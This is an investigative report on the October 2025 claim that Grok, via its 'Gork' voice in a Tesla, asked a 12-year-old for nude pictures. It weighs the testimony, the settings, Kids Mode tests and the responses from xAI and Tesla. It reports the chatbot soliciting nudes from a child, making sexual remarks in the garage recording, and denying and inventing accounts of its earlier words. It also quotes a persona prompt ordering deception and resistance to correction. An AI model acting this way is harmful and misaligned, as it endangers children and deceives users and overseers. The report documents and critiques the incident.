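# The October 2025 report that Grok in a Tesla asked a 12-year-old for nude pictures

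## What happened in the car and how well it is documented

In October 2025 the Toronto journalist Farah Nasser said that Grok, the chatbot built into her Tesla, had asked her 12-year-old son to send nudes during a chat about soccer. xAI, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, launched in 2023, makes Grok. Nasser posted a video about the incident on TikTok, where it drew millions of views, and CBC News, the news arm of Canada's public broadcaster, reported her account in late October. Outlets in Canada, the United States and Britain also reported the story.

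Nobody recorded the request, and the only evidence for it is the word of Nasser, who was driving and says she heard it. A little later, after sending the children indoors, she recorded a second conversation, between herself and Grok, in the family's garage. Much of the coverage conflates the two conversations, although they support quite different conclusions.

### Grok and its settings

Tesla began putting Grok in its American cars in July 2025. Every new Tesla came with it from 12 July, Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune. Older cars could get it through a software update if they had the right processor and an internet connection, according to Tesla's support page, *Grok*. Canadian drivers got it in October, automatically in some cars, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025). Nasser's family had owned their Model 3 since 2022, but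 the chatbot was new to them. A driver or passenger can open Grok without an account, either from the touchscreen or by holding down a button on the steering wheel. Grok cannot operate the car.

Four settings affect how Grok talks, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them up. The voice is the named speaker. The car journalist Accardi lists five in *Tesla's Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*: Ara, Eve, Rex, Sal and Gork. Each has a short label, and Gork's is "lazy male". The personality mode is a separate choice of behaviour. Before the launch, Not Tesla App's *Tesla Update 2025.20 Tear Down Reveals Grok Personalities and Icons* listed fourteen modes found in Tesla's software, from Assistant and Kids' Stories to Sexy and Unhinged. The NSFW ("not safe for work") setting is a switch for adult content, and Kids Mode is a switch meant to make replies suitable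 for children. Both switches appear in screenshots of the unreleased car software, which a hacker posted on X and Tesla Oracle described in *Hacker leaks Tesla Grok UI, voice types, personas, modes, HW3 compatibility*.

Tesla Oracle reported that every voice in that early version came with the same personality modes, so a user could presumably combine Gork with the Assistant or Storyteller mode. When Grok later reached British cars, Auto Express listed five personality modes rated 18+: Unhinged, Motivation, Argumentative, Romantic and Sexy. The rating applied to the modes, and the magazine described the voices as differing in tone. A user could therefore pick a crude voice without selecting anything marked as adult, which is what Nasser says her son did.

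Gork is a misspelling of Grok. Frank Landymore, writing about Nasser's story for the news site Futurism, calls the misspelling deliberate and says it had become a running joke among Musk and his fans. Some weeks before the hacker's screenshots appeared, Musk had changed his display name on X to "Gorklon Rust". Anyone who followed Musk online would have had some idea of what Gork was, but a parent would not have learned it from the words "lazy male" on a touchscreen.

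### The drive home

Nasser was driving home from school with her son, her 10-year-old daughter and the daughter's friend, also 10. Daily Hive, a Canadian news site that described her video closely, lists all three children, but retellings of the CBC report mention only the son and daughter. The family had had no trouble with Grok until then. Accardi wrote that the boy had asked it about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got an ordinary answer.

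He then changed the voice to Gork. Accardi, who drew on CBC's report, places this before the soccer question, so in that account the whole soccer conversation was in the Gork voice. The boy asked whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was better. Grok favoured Ronaldo and began trash-talking Messi, and the boy joined in. According to Nasser, Grok then said, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

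She told CBC that it had been "just a conversation about soccer" up to that point. Her TikTok caption differs slightly, describing a debate that "turned sexual within minutes", which could mean one sudden remark or a brief build-up. The caption also only paraphrases the request. The exact wording comes from her later account to CBC, so it is quoted from memory, though the sentence was short and startling.

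She said the NSFW setting was off and Kids Mode was not on. In a direct message to BroBible, she said they had not been using a "spicy or unhinged" mode either (*‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*). That rules out some personality modes, but none of these accounts identifies the one in use.

The evidence supports dating the incident to mid-October, but not much more precisely. *Toronto Mother Alleges Tesla's Grok Asked Her 12-Year-Old for Nude Photos*, a Ground News summary of other outlets' stories, gives 17 October without indicating which outlet supplied the date. That date is plausible, since it was a Friday, a school day, and Grok reached Canadian cars that month. Landymore says only "earlier this month" and Accardi "last month".

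MobileSyrup reported that CBC could not verify the conversation. CBC probably could not have done so without help from Tesla or xAI, but Tesla did not respond to its questions and xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply. If a copy of the exchange survives, xAI most likely has it, because Tesla says that xAI processes what people say to Grok and that the conversations stay anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the customer or the vehicle.

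That leaves Nasser's testimony, which is fairly good for testimony. She was in the car and heard the remark. She has worked for Global News and CBC, and a journalist who invented a story about her own child would have a lot to lose. She started filming as soon as she had parked, and what she later told reporters fits her caption. However, she was the only adult present, she was driving, and the one passenger from outside the family was a 10-year-old. Her account is the most likely version of events, but it is weaker evidence than a log or a recording would be.

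### The recording in the garage

Nasser wrote that she wished she had recorded the original exchange. Once in the garage, she told the children to go inside and tested whether it would happen again. Daily Hive and BroBible both describe the resulting video, and their accounts agree on nearly everything.

She first tells the camera that she feels she is going to throw up and cannot believe the last thing Grok said. She then asks Grok to recall its earlier conversation with the children about Ronaldo and Messi. Grok answers, "That's impossible to know, you weirdo." BroBible takes this as a refusal to recall the chat, though Grok could just as well be answering who the better player is.

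She asks again, and this time Grok blames an "evil twin" called Ronaldo, who supposedly thinks he is better than Messi, and adds a homophobic remark about football. It then suggests chicken wings, flirting with the waitress, and getting drunk and rating strangers out of ten.

Nasser then says that Grok had earlier asked her to send it something, and asks what it was. Grok replies, "A nude, probably." When she asks why, it answers with a crude line about being sexually aroused.

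She then tells Grok that it had been talking to a 10-year-old and had told the child to send a nude. In Daily Hive's transcription, Grok denies it and says this would be illegal "unless you're role-playing as one, but don't". BroBible prints the same line without "but don't". The omission matters because those words take back what otherwise reads as an open invitation. Even in the longer version, Grok responds to hearing about a child with a joke about sexual role-play.

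She repeats the accusation once more. Grok replies that perhaps it made a "typo", although the conversation was spoken, and that it had meant to ask for a newt because it is into lizards. The video ends with Nasser looking at the camera in frustration.

The recording shows Grok speaking to Nasser, an adult, in sexual terms and continuing to joke after she said it had been talking to a child. The published accounts don't mention her saying anything sexual first. The settings rest on Nasser's word, but if she is right about them, switching off NSFW content did not stop this voice from talking about nudes.

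The recording is much weaker evidence of what Grok had said to the boy, even though "A nude, probably" sounds like a confession. A chatbot like Grok composes each reply by predicting likely words from the text it is given, which normally includes the conversation so far. The model can draw on the earlier chat if it is still in that text, but it will often produce a plausible answer even if the chat is gone. After an earlier episode in which Grok had offered an explanation of its own misbehaviour, the technology newsletter Platformer warned in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* that all chatbots make things up and that Grok in particular should not be trusted on such questions.

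It is not known whether the soccer chat was still available to Grok in the garage. Tesla lets people use Grok signed in, which syncs their history across devices, or as a guest without an account, and reports of the incident don't specify which the family used. Tech Dev Notes' *Voice* (2025), a third-party guide to the voice feature, lists a ten-minute inactivity limit for voice sessions. If the car had the same limit and the garage was close, the session may still have been open. But nobody has reported how long the rest of the drive took or whether someone closed the chat on the way.

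The transcript gives only slight clues about whether Grok could see its earlier request. Grok's mention of Ronaldo and Messi isn't evidence of memory, because Nasser had just named both. In both written accounts, Grok uses the word "nude" before she does, in answer to a question that mentioned only "something". This is consistent with the model seeing the earlier request, but a flirtatious character might also say it after being told it had asked someone to send it something. Grok's "probably" also sounds more like a guess than a recollection.

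There is some record of how flirtatious the character was meant to be. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user speaks. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had at one point exposed the prompts for several of its personas. The Tech Dev Notes guide, dated 7 September 2025, some weeks before the incident, prints what it says is the prompt for Gork. The text describes a lazy, sarcastic troll who is "a bit of a flirt" and sexually forward. It includes the line "NEVER CONFIRM WHAT YOU'VE BEEN TOLD" and tells the model to give wrong or funny answers to serious questions, to be stubborn when people try to correct it, and to claim to be a real person.

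xAI has not confirmed that the car used this text, so it can only suggest an explanation. But it fits the garage conversation closely. The insult, the evil twin, the flat denial and the newt are all what those instructions would produce, whatever had happened during the drive. If the text is genuine, Grok's denials count for nothing as evidence, and neither does its apparent admission, since the character was under orders to be unreliable. On the other hand, the same instructions make Nasser's story easier to believe. A voice told to be flirtatious and random could well ask for nudes during some banter about Messi, and the prompt as published contains nothing about what to do if the person talking is a child. There is one small misfit: the prompt also forbids follow-up questions, and the request she describes took the form of a question. Models break rules like that often enough for it not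 to weigh much.

### How the details changed in the press

Nearly every account, including Nasser's own to CBC, gives the boy's age as 12, but one of the headlines that Ground News collected gives it as 10. The discrepancy probably comes from the recording, in which Nasser tells Grok that it had been talking to a 10-year-old. She may have been thinking of the two girls, or she may have misspoken in the heat of the moment.

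More seriously, some coverage describes Gork as the default, although Nasser said that her son had chosen this voice. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Accused of Asking Nudes From Minor* calls it a "default" and "less provocative" personality. Landymore correctly reports that the boy chose it, but a few lines later expresses alarm that the "default version of the bot" would go so far. Any child who pressed the button would have heard Gork if it were the default, but by Nasser's account a child had to select it first, though with little warning of what it was.

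Nasser has said plainly that Kids Mode was not enabled. The same IBTimes UK article's subheading, which says that child-safe settings were on, is therefore wrong unless it means that the NSFW setting was off. The article also reports that the chatbot claimed to be in an "unhinged" mode, but neither of the detailed descriptions of the video includes that line. Even if Grok did say it, a chatbot's statement about its own settings is poor evidence of them, and Nasser told BroBible the opposite.

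Other outlets altered the request. VOCM, a local radio station, reported that the chatbot asked whether the boy had any nude pictures of himself, rather than asking him to send some. A second IBTimes UK article, *Outraged Mum Blasts Elon Musk's AI 'Grok'*, placed the demand that a child "send nudes" in the garage recording, although the camera had not captured it. Ground News introduced Nasser's description of her settings with "Settings checks show", although the only basis for this was her own statement.

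BroBible reported more than 3 million views of the video, Daily Hive 3.4 million, Ground News more than 4 million and IBTimes UK 4.5 million. These counts are probably consistent, since the outlets looked at different times and a popular video gains views from day to day.

The most official-looking account of the incident is an entry dated 28 October in an online monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025) uses the word "reportedly" at first, but then states as fact that the system "malfunctioned or failed to adequately filter" content and that this "directly caused harm". It therefore classes the event as an incident and not merely a hazard. The summary and the reasoning, which software wrote from press coverage, are both labelled "AI generated", and a notice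 above them says the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The entry omits that Kids Mode was not on and that CBC could not verify the conversation, and its finding of harm rests on the same single witness as the news stories it summarises.

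## Whether the product or the way it was used was at fault

Even if Nasser's account is right, people can disagree about whether Tesla and xAI put an unsafe product into a family car or whether a 12-year-old should never have been talking to it with the child setting turned off. Nasser is the best-known critic of the product. The view that the way it was used was at fault appears mostly as a caveat in news reports, and neither company argued it when CBC asked for comment.

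### The case against the product

The companies plainly expected some children to talk to Grok in family cars. The personality modes that Not a Tesla App found before the launch included two for children, Kids' Stories and Kids' Trivia Games. Children's use of Grok is also harder to supervise in a car than on a phone, because everyone in the car hears the voice that one passenger picks. Two 10-year-olds were in the car when Nasser's son picked a voice.

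There was some warning in the summer of 2025, when InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’* described TikTok clips in which Grok swore and ranted in Teslas. The site suspected that some clips were staged, but pointed out that lewd comments in a car could alarm drivers or upset passengers. It also noted that Tesla's support page did not mention unfiltered modes.

Nasser's own complaint is about the label. "'Lazy male' doesn't describe Gork," she told CBC, in a passage that Accardi quotes. She added that "R-rated" or "spicy" would have kept her son from pressing the button. He might have pressed it anyway, but such a label would at least have alerted Nasser.

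The "Gork" label existed before Grok was available in Teslas, where drivers later got it too. Social Media Today traced the name to a typing error by Musk, who was trying to summon Grok on X, and reported that X then added a "lazy male" voice called Gork to Grok's options.

A description of the sound is adequate for the other voices. The prompts that Tech Dev Notes prints for Ara, Rex and Sal contain little more than a name, a type of voice and some rules about languages, so "calm male" covers most of what there is to know about Rex. Gork's prompt, however, creates a whole character. xAI was franker about its personality modes. The same guide gives the description of Unhinged as "Totally unhinged and vulgar", which warned users what to expect. Gork's prompt contains the order "BE SUPER UNHINGED", but this was hidden from users choosing a voice.

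A parent who sees that the NSFW setting is off will reasonably expect no sexual talk, and a request for nudes is clearly sexual.

The argument that protection for children should be on by default depends on comparing the inconvenience to adults with the harm to children. The problems with the label and the switch aren't enough to establish it, since Tesla could instead have written a better label or made the NSFW setting cover the voices. An adult who wants a crude voice loses a few seconds turning it on, while a child can't unhear a sexual request. For sexual content, this seems to favour a cautious default fairly clearly. The case is less clear for Kids Mode as a whole, which might make Grok much less useful to the adults who bought the car.

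Some critics blame xAI's general approach. Techzine compared Grok's Sexy voice mode to a phone sex line and said xAI was taking the opposite approach to companies such as OpenAI, whose voice mode did not allow explicit sexual talk. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an early 2026 essay in the newsletter The Present Age, argues that xAI deliberately built Grok to be "less restricted" than its competitors and so told users that its guardrails were negotiable. The essay is about Grok's sexualised editing of photographs on X and doesn't discuss Nasser's case. Still, because xAI deliberately sells provocative characters, it has more reason than most companies to check where they will appear.

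### The case for user responsibility

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 9 June, required users to be at least 13. Anyone aged 13 to 17 needed permission from a parent or guardian, who also had to agree to the terms. (MobileSyrup wrote that the permission rule covered teenagers "under 17", but 17-year-olds needed it too.) This version applied at the time of the incident, because, as Zhu (2025), in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, reported, a monitoring service detected its replacement on 5 November. Nasser's son was therefore below the minimum age, and under these terms his mother's permission could not have made up for that.

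The terms also warned that if users chose certain features or used suggestive or coarse language, the replies might involve "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". xAI urged parents to monitor their teenagers' use, and said that parents who used Grok in conversations with their children "must make use of" its controls to select suitable features. The terms made users responsible for judging whether the output was appropriate for them.

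The choices made in the car also bear on the question of fault. Kids Mode was available but off. Grok had separate switches for Kids Mode and adult content, which suggests that turning off adult content did not make it suitable for children, just as a film without pornography can still be wrong for a 10-year-old. The boy chose the Gork voice himself and joined in the trash talk. The car's owner was sitting beside or in front of him, knew that he was talking to a chatbot, and could have stopped the conversation. Adults may want a rude chatbot in their own car, and the owner, unlike the manufacturer, can see who the passengers are.

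Tesla also gave owners some notice that the feature was unfinished. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* still described Grok as in "early Beta" months after the incident. Critics could fairly ask why Tesla put an unfinished chatbot in a family car.

Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger whom VOCM interviewed about the incident, comes closest to this view among the people named. He advised parents to check a chatbot's safety features before letting children use it, and to treat chatbots as "digital strangers". Accardi introduced the age rules with "To be fair", and MobileSyrup said they were worth noting. None of them blamed Nasser. xAI wrote its terms for all users before the incident, so they show what it asked of parents in general and aren't a response to her.

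The age limit is the weaker part of this case. If the boy had been 13 and had his mother's permission, he could have had the same conversation with the same settings without breaking the age rule. The limit also does little to keep children out, since guests need no account. None of the reports mentions whether anyone in the family had seen or accepted the terms.

xAI's own product also makes it hard to argue that young children were never supposed to talk to Grok. The terms themselves envisage parents using it for "entertaining discussions" with their children. According to the Tech Dev Notes guide, the prompt for Kids Story Time asks for simple vocabulary and allows the model to mispronounce words "as a kid does". Few 13-year-olds would put up with that. The companies evidently had younger children in mind, at least in the modes made for them.

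The presence of an adult is also a weak reason for blaming the way Grok was used. Nasser could end the conversation after the remark, but she was driving and could not have known it was coming. The only remaining reason is that she could have turned on Kids Mode.

### How a chat about soccer could turn sexual

Grok could make a request like the one Nasser describes without an unusual malfunction. The explanation that follows is inference, because neither a log nor the car's actual instructions are public.

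The model would have received Gork's instructions before the boy spoke. There is some reason to trust the version of them in the Tech Dev Notes guide. The guide contains, word for word, the passages that 404 Media quoted from a conspiracy theorist prompt exposed on Grok's website in August 2025. This suggests that the guide draws on real prompts, but it doesn't authenticate the Gork text, because the guide came later and may have copied the conspiracy theorist prompt from the exposed material.

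The Gork text describes a flirtatious troll and gives the model 22 sample exchanges to imitate. In one, the user opens with a flirtatious greeting and gets a sexual compliment back. In others, the reply is flirtatious even though the user wasn't flirting. A plain hello gets a pet name, and a question about who the pyramids were built for gets a slang word for attractive women. Language models tend to follow the pattern of examples in their instructions, and these examples include suggestive answers to innocent questions.

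The banter would also have become part of the text that the model was continuing. With Grok mocking Messi and the boy playing along, it would have read like two friends trying to outdo each other. "Send nudes" is an old internet joke, and it is not a very surprising next line from a character who is supposed to be random, flirtatious and apparently stoned. Andrews told VOCM something similar, that chatbots don't understand ethics, tone or intent.

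The model probably had no good signal that it was talking to a child. A guest session would have revealed nothing about the user's age, and a parent's account would have pointed to an adult. If the system converts speech to text before the model receives it, as many voice assistants do, the sound of a young voice would also have been lost. Even clear hints about age might not have helped. When Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested Grok some weeks later, its testers mentioned classes, parents and even being underage without getting more careful answers. Klein (2026), in *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, describes a user who complained about a teacher in English class, which is a much stronger clue to age than a debate about Ronaldo. Grok responded with a rant about English teachers being trained to gaslight their pupils.

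After that, only an output filter could have stopped the remark, and if Nasser is right about the settings, the NSFW switch did not work as one. Grok may also have misheard something the boy said as suggestive, and a driver would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

If the car used instructions like the published ones, the model behaved roughly as xAI had instructed, and the mistake was offering that character to passengers under an innocuous label. Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, told Klein that Grok's provocative style is "a feature, not a bug". He was speaking of the chatbot in general, but the description fits Gork well. If the car used a milder prompt, the remark looks more like a rare error. xAI would still be responsible for it, but would have had less reason to expect it.

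### Whether Kids Mode would have prevented it

The most thorough outside test of Kids Mode is Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). Testing ran from November 2025, after the incident, to 22 January 2026. Testers created accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some with true ages entered in the app and others with false ones. They tried text, voice, images, video and the companion characters, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode both on and off. They avoided sophisticated ways around safeguards, reasoning that most teenagers wouldn't know them.

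The tests covered the iPhone app, the Grok website and the @grok account on X, but not Grok in a car. They included no accounts for children under 13.

The assessment found that the website did not ask for an age. With an account set to age 14 and Kids Mode on, Grok called sexual assault "regret sex" and readily told a joke mocking obese people. The image generator still produced sexualised pictures in Kids Mode. Good Rudi, a red panda, was the only companion open to users who gave an age under 18, but during long conversations it slipped into the voices of adult companions and into sexual role-play. The assessment rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable", and Common Sense Media's (2026) press release quoted Torney as saying that "Kids Mode doesn't work". X did not respond when Education Week, which published Klein's article, asked about the conclusions.

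The Good Rudi result is the most relevant to Nasser's case, because a character meant for minors drifted into sexual talk as the conversation went on. Other examples are harder to apply. The assessment reports that Grok talked explicitly with teenage users about fetishes and said it would watch a teenager's content on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. These conversations appear in the part about Kids Mode, but the passage doesn't specify whether Kids Mode was on. An example in the same part about violence and drugs came from the @grok account on X, which replies publicly and, according to the testers, has looser guardrails than the app.

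The assessment also gives examples of failures without counting how many attempts produced nothing objectionable. Some of the prompts were deliberately edgy or ambiguous, unlike a question about two soccer players. The assessment shows that Kids Mode could fail, but not how often it did so in ordinary conversation. A setting that lets some bad replies through might still have blocked this one.

Kids Mode would probably have prevented the remark, but this is a guess, since nobody is known to have tested it in the car. When app users gave an age under 18, the only voice modes they could open were Kids Story Time and Kids Trivia Game. If Kids Mode in the car worked the same way, the boy would have been talking to a storyteller or quiz host told to be friendly and age-appropriate, and the conversation with Gork might never have begun. But voice and personality mode are separate choices, so he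 might still have been able to keep Gork's voice and, with it, some of Gork's instructions.

The table compares the setup that Nasser reported with two alternatives. The NSFW setting is off in all three.

| Setup | What users were told | Evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gork voice, Kids Mode off (as reported) | "Lazy male"; adult content off | Nasser's testimony; her recording of sexual replies to an adult; an unconfirmed prompt | The personality mode; what the NSFW switch blocked; how often Gork makes such remarks |
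| Gork voice, Kids Mode on | Replies meant to suit children | Failures that Common Sense Media found in the app; no published test in a car | Whether Kids Mode removes Gork or overrides its instructions |
| Rex voice, Kids Mode off | "Calm male"; adult content off | A plain prompt in the Tech Dev Notes guide; an ordinary answer about sugar before the boy switched to Gork | Which voice gave that answer; whether long banter with Rex would also turn sexual |

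Changing the voice may have been the simplest protection if the published prompts are accurate, but nothing on the screen would have given a parent a reason to change it.

### What the dispute turns on

The answer depends a good deal on what "NSFW off" covered. The switch may have locked only the personality modes rated for adults and not the voices, in which case it did less than its name implied. It may have been designed to block explicit descriptions of sex but not innuendo, in which case xAI made a strange choice if it allowed requests for nudes. Or it may have been supposed to block all sexual talk and failed. The garage recording is some evidence against a single slip, because the sexual replies in it continued over several turns. In all three cases, a parent who relied on the switch made a reasonable mistake, unless the car displayed an explanation of the switch's limits, which none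 of the accounts of the incident mentions.

The case for user responsibility depends on whether Kids Mode worked in the car. Anyone with a Tesla running the October 2025 software could have checked whether Gork stayed on the menu with Kids Mode on, and if it did, repeated the soccer argument with it a few hundred times. If Gork disappeared or its replies were appropriate, Nasser had an easy precaution available and didn't take it. If its replies were still inappropriate, the advice to use Kids Mode was worth little, and the children of careful parents were at risk too. It would also help to know how prominently the car showed the setting, since owners who didn't notice it were unlikely to turn it on.

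The label "lazy male" can be judged without an experiment. It describes how a voice sounds, but Nasser's recording shows that Gork also had a manner many parents would want to know about before a child selected it. Even someone who thinks she should have turned on Kids Mode can accept that. The people who wrote the voice's instructions and put it on the menu were best placed to tell her what it was like.

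## How Tesla and xAI answered, and what changed in the car

Tesla, xAI and Musk are not known to have publicly addressed Nasser's account. Tesla did not answer CBC's questions. xAI's press address sent CBC what appeared to be an automated message, which MobileSyrup (2025) quotes as "Legacy media lies." xAI's media department gave Daily Hive the same answer for its article *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request*.

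Although the reply reads like an accusation that the story was false, it is no evidence against Nasser, because xAI evidently sent it whether or not the company disputed the facts. Fortune (2026) received the same automated reply in January 2026 when it asked about sexualised images that people were making with Grok, and X did not deny that those images existed.

Musk's companies tend to post on X when they want to explain something about Grok, as they did in July 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. The lack of any known post about Nasser's case is therefore more significant than the automated email.

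### The explanation xAI gave in July 2025

xAI had been far more forthcoming three months before the incident. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, xAI paused the replies that evening. Late on the Friday of that week it posted an apology and a technical explanation.

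xAI traced the problem to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them cause a behaviour. It blamed three passages, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of an engaging answer, and to go along with whatever earlier posts in a thread had said.

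xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it was publishing the new system prompt. Outsiders had to take the experiments on trust, but they at least got a specific cause to argue about and a prompt to read.

Three months before Nasser's drive home, xAI had publicly concluded that a few prompt lines about sounding human and engaging could override Grok's better behaviour. The Gork prompt that Tech Dev Notes published goes much further, telling the model to be unhinged and to claim to be a real person. The July fault was in written replies on X, so fixing it would not have fixed the voice feature, but it gave xAI good reason to check its other prompts for the same problem.

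The differences between the two cases partly excuse the silence. The July posts were public and xAI could examine them itself, while Nasser described one remark in a private conversation. No company can publish an investigation of every complaint about a chatbot. But this complaint came with a video that millions of people had watched and questions from a national broadcaster, and xAI could easily have said that it was looking into it.

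### What a post-mortem would have contained

A post-mortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and what it changed. A useful one for this incident would have had five parts.

| Part | Who could supply it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | xAI, if it kept one; perhaps the family, if they were signed in | Whether Grok made the request, and what led up to it |
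| Active settings | xAI, or possibly Tesla from the car | The personality mode, and whether the NSFW setting and Kids Mode were off |
| Gork's instructions | xAI | Whether the published prompt is genuine and whether cars used it |
| Cause | xAI, by repeating the conversation many times | Whether the remark was a rare error or normal for the character |
| Correction | xAI for the model and its instructions; Tesla for the car's menus | Whether another child could have the same conversation |

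Tesla probably could not have supplied the log if conversations are as anonymous to the carmaker as it says. Tesla had already said much the same in its July 2025 release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla update 2025.26.4 goes wide release, Grok bug fixed* (2025), so it did not adopt this position in response to Nasser. Tesla could still have answered questions about its own part of the product, such as why the menu described Gork as "lazy male" and whether anyone had tested that voice with children in mind.

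The same privacy arrangement might have made the conversation harder for xAI to find. xAI could presumably have looked it up by account if the family was signed in, but if they used guest mode, it would have had to search by date and content, assuming it keeps guest conversations at all. A mid-October exchange in the Gork voice about Ronaldo, Messi and nudes should be fairly distinctive, and xAI could also have asked Nasser for the time of the drive.

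Tech Dev Notes lists text transcripts among the features of Grok's voice mode, so if the family was signed in, the mother might have found the exchange in the phone app. Nobody has published such a transcript. That could be because the family used Grok as a guest, because the transcript feature didn't cover the car, or because she never thought to look.

Privacy is a reason not to publish a child's conversation, but xAI could have confirmed or corrected the account privately with his mother and let her decide what to tell CBC. Most of the table doesn't depend on the conversation log. Even if the log was gone, xAI could have released Gork's instructions, run the soccer argument a few thousand times and reported how often the character asked for nudes. xAI said it had done something close to this in July.

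### The lawsuits over images and the company's reply

On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X, and this time a spokesperson answered at length. By then xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and had a new name. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), published by Newsweek, lists among the defendants two called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Oregon's press release, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), still refers to SpaceX's AI and social media subsidiaries as xAI.

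The suits are about sexualised images that people made with Grok, including images of children, not about the chatbot in Teslas. New Mexico's suit also concerns images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X in January 2026 and began to scrutinise xAI, also over images. None of these cases has produced a finding about what Grok said to Nasser's son.

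The scale is also very different. Oregon's complaint cites a study of 20,000 randomly sampled Grok images by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From that sample, the group estimated that users had created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Oregon accuses the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards and of failing to test and filter the image tools properly before release.

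In the statement Silverman quotes, which the company also posted on X, SpaceXSI called protecting children "non-negotiable". It said it had tightened the image generator's protections earlier in the year, and that classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, now checked every prompt and every output. The company blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and tried to get around its safeguards, and said it reported them to the police. Oregon disputes how well the protections work, citing later tests in which Grok could still produce sexualised images.

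The statement is about Grok Imagine, the image generator, and doesn't mention voice conversations. But if Nasser's account is right, Grok plainly fell short of the spokesperson's standard that sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok". It is also harder to blame users in this case. The boy was below the minimum age, but by his mother's account nobody in the car was trying to get around any safeguards. And if the company can check every image before a user sees it, it could presumably check a short spoken reply for requests for nudes, though doing so without delaying the conversation may be harder.

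Unsurprisingly, two state governments got a fuller answer than a journalist did. A lawsuit can lead to penalties and court orders, and the company's lawyers would have had to deal with the allegations anyway.

### What changed in the car

Tesla has updated Grok many times since October 2025, and most of the changes have made it more useful as an assistant. Before the December 2025 holiday update, Grok could only chat. The update let it add and edit destinations when set to the Assistant personality, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Starts Rolling Out 2025 Holiday Update With Grok Navigation Beta*.

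In February 2026 Tesla brought Grok to Europe with version 2026.2.6. The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* lists five modes for over-18s and two for children, and names the voices as Ara, Eve, Leo, Rex and Sal. Gork is not among them, and Auto Express' *Talk dirty to me* describes no voice like a "lazy male".

Since the spring, drivers have also been able to start Grok by saying "Hey Grok". Tesla-Info's *Tesla Software Release 2026.14.2* (2026) lists Canada among the countries where cars had received the release. An owner has to turn the feature on, but a child in the back could then presumably open Grok without reaching the touchscreen or the steering wheel.

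The Parental Controls in Version 2026.20, released on 30 May 2026, let an owner block three apps, Browser, Theater and Arcade, according to the notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026). Grok is not on the list, although the update came seven months after a widely reported complaint about a child and Grok. Tesla may have thought that Kids Mode already protected children well enough, but Common Sense Media's tests of the Grok app had cast doubt on that by then.

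A summer update added a lock for the rear display. Electrek calls it a parental control because passengers in the back can watch the screen, but only people in the front can change what is playing. The lock would not have affected Grok's voice, which everyone in the car can hear.

The August 2026 release notes collected by Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla's software, still list only Browser, Theater and Arcade under Parental Controls. By then Grok could also make phone calls, play music and adjust the climate. Tesla described the voices and personalities as "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged", in the same words it had used in July 2025. The August notes don't name the voices, so it is unclear from them whether Gork was still available in Canada or the United States.

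*Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Tesla connected Grok to owners' email, calendars and files in September. Tesla released version 2026.38 at the end of that month and has issued further updates since, so the August notes may no longer describe the current menus.

### Quiet correction or ordinary development

Tesla and xAI may have dealt with the problem but preferred not to admit it. The best evidence is the British list of voices four months after the incident, which had four of the five that Accardi had listed when reporting Nasser's story, with Leo in place of Gork. Removing Gork would be the obvious way for xAI to prevent a repeat without saying anything.

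But the British list doesn't prove that Gork disappeared from the cars that had it. Tesla may never have offered the voice in Europe, perhaps because a joke about a misspelling on X didn't seem worth the trouble. The two British articles probably drew on the same Tesla announcement, which could have been incomplete. The Tech Dev Notes guide had already listed Leo alongside Gork in September 2025, so Leo wasn't created after the incident as a replacement. Even if the companies did drop Gork everywhere that winter, the uproar over Grok's images in January 2026 would explain it at least as well as the Toronto incident.

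The other changes give the theory little support. All five adult modes and both children's modes appear in the September 2025 guide, so at most the 18+ labels were new to the car, and it is unclear whether Canadian drivers already saw those labels in October. Any carmaker would want a voice assistant to handle navigation, phone calls and email. Tesla also made Grok easier to start by voice and left it off a new list of things that parents can block, which a company responding to Nasser would be unlikely to do.

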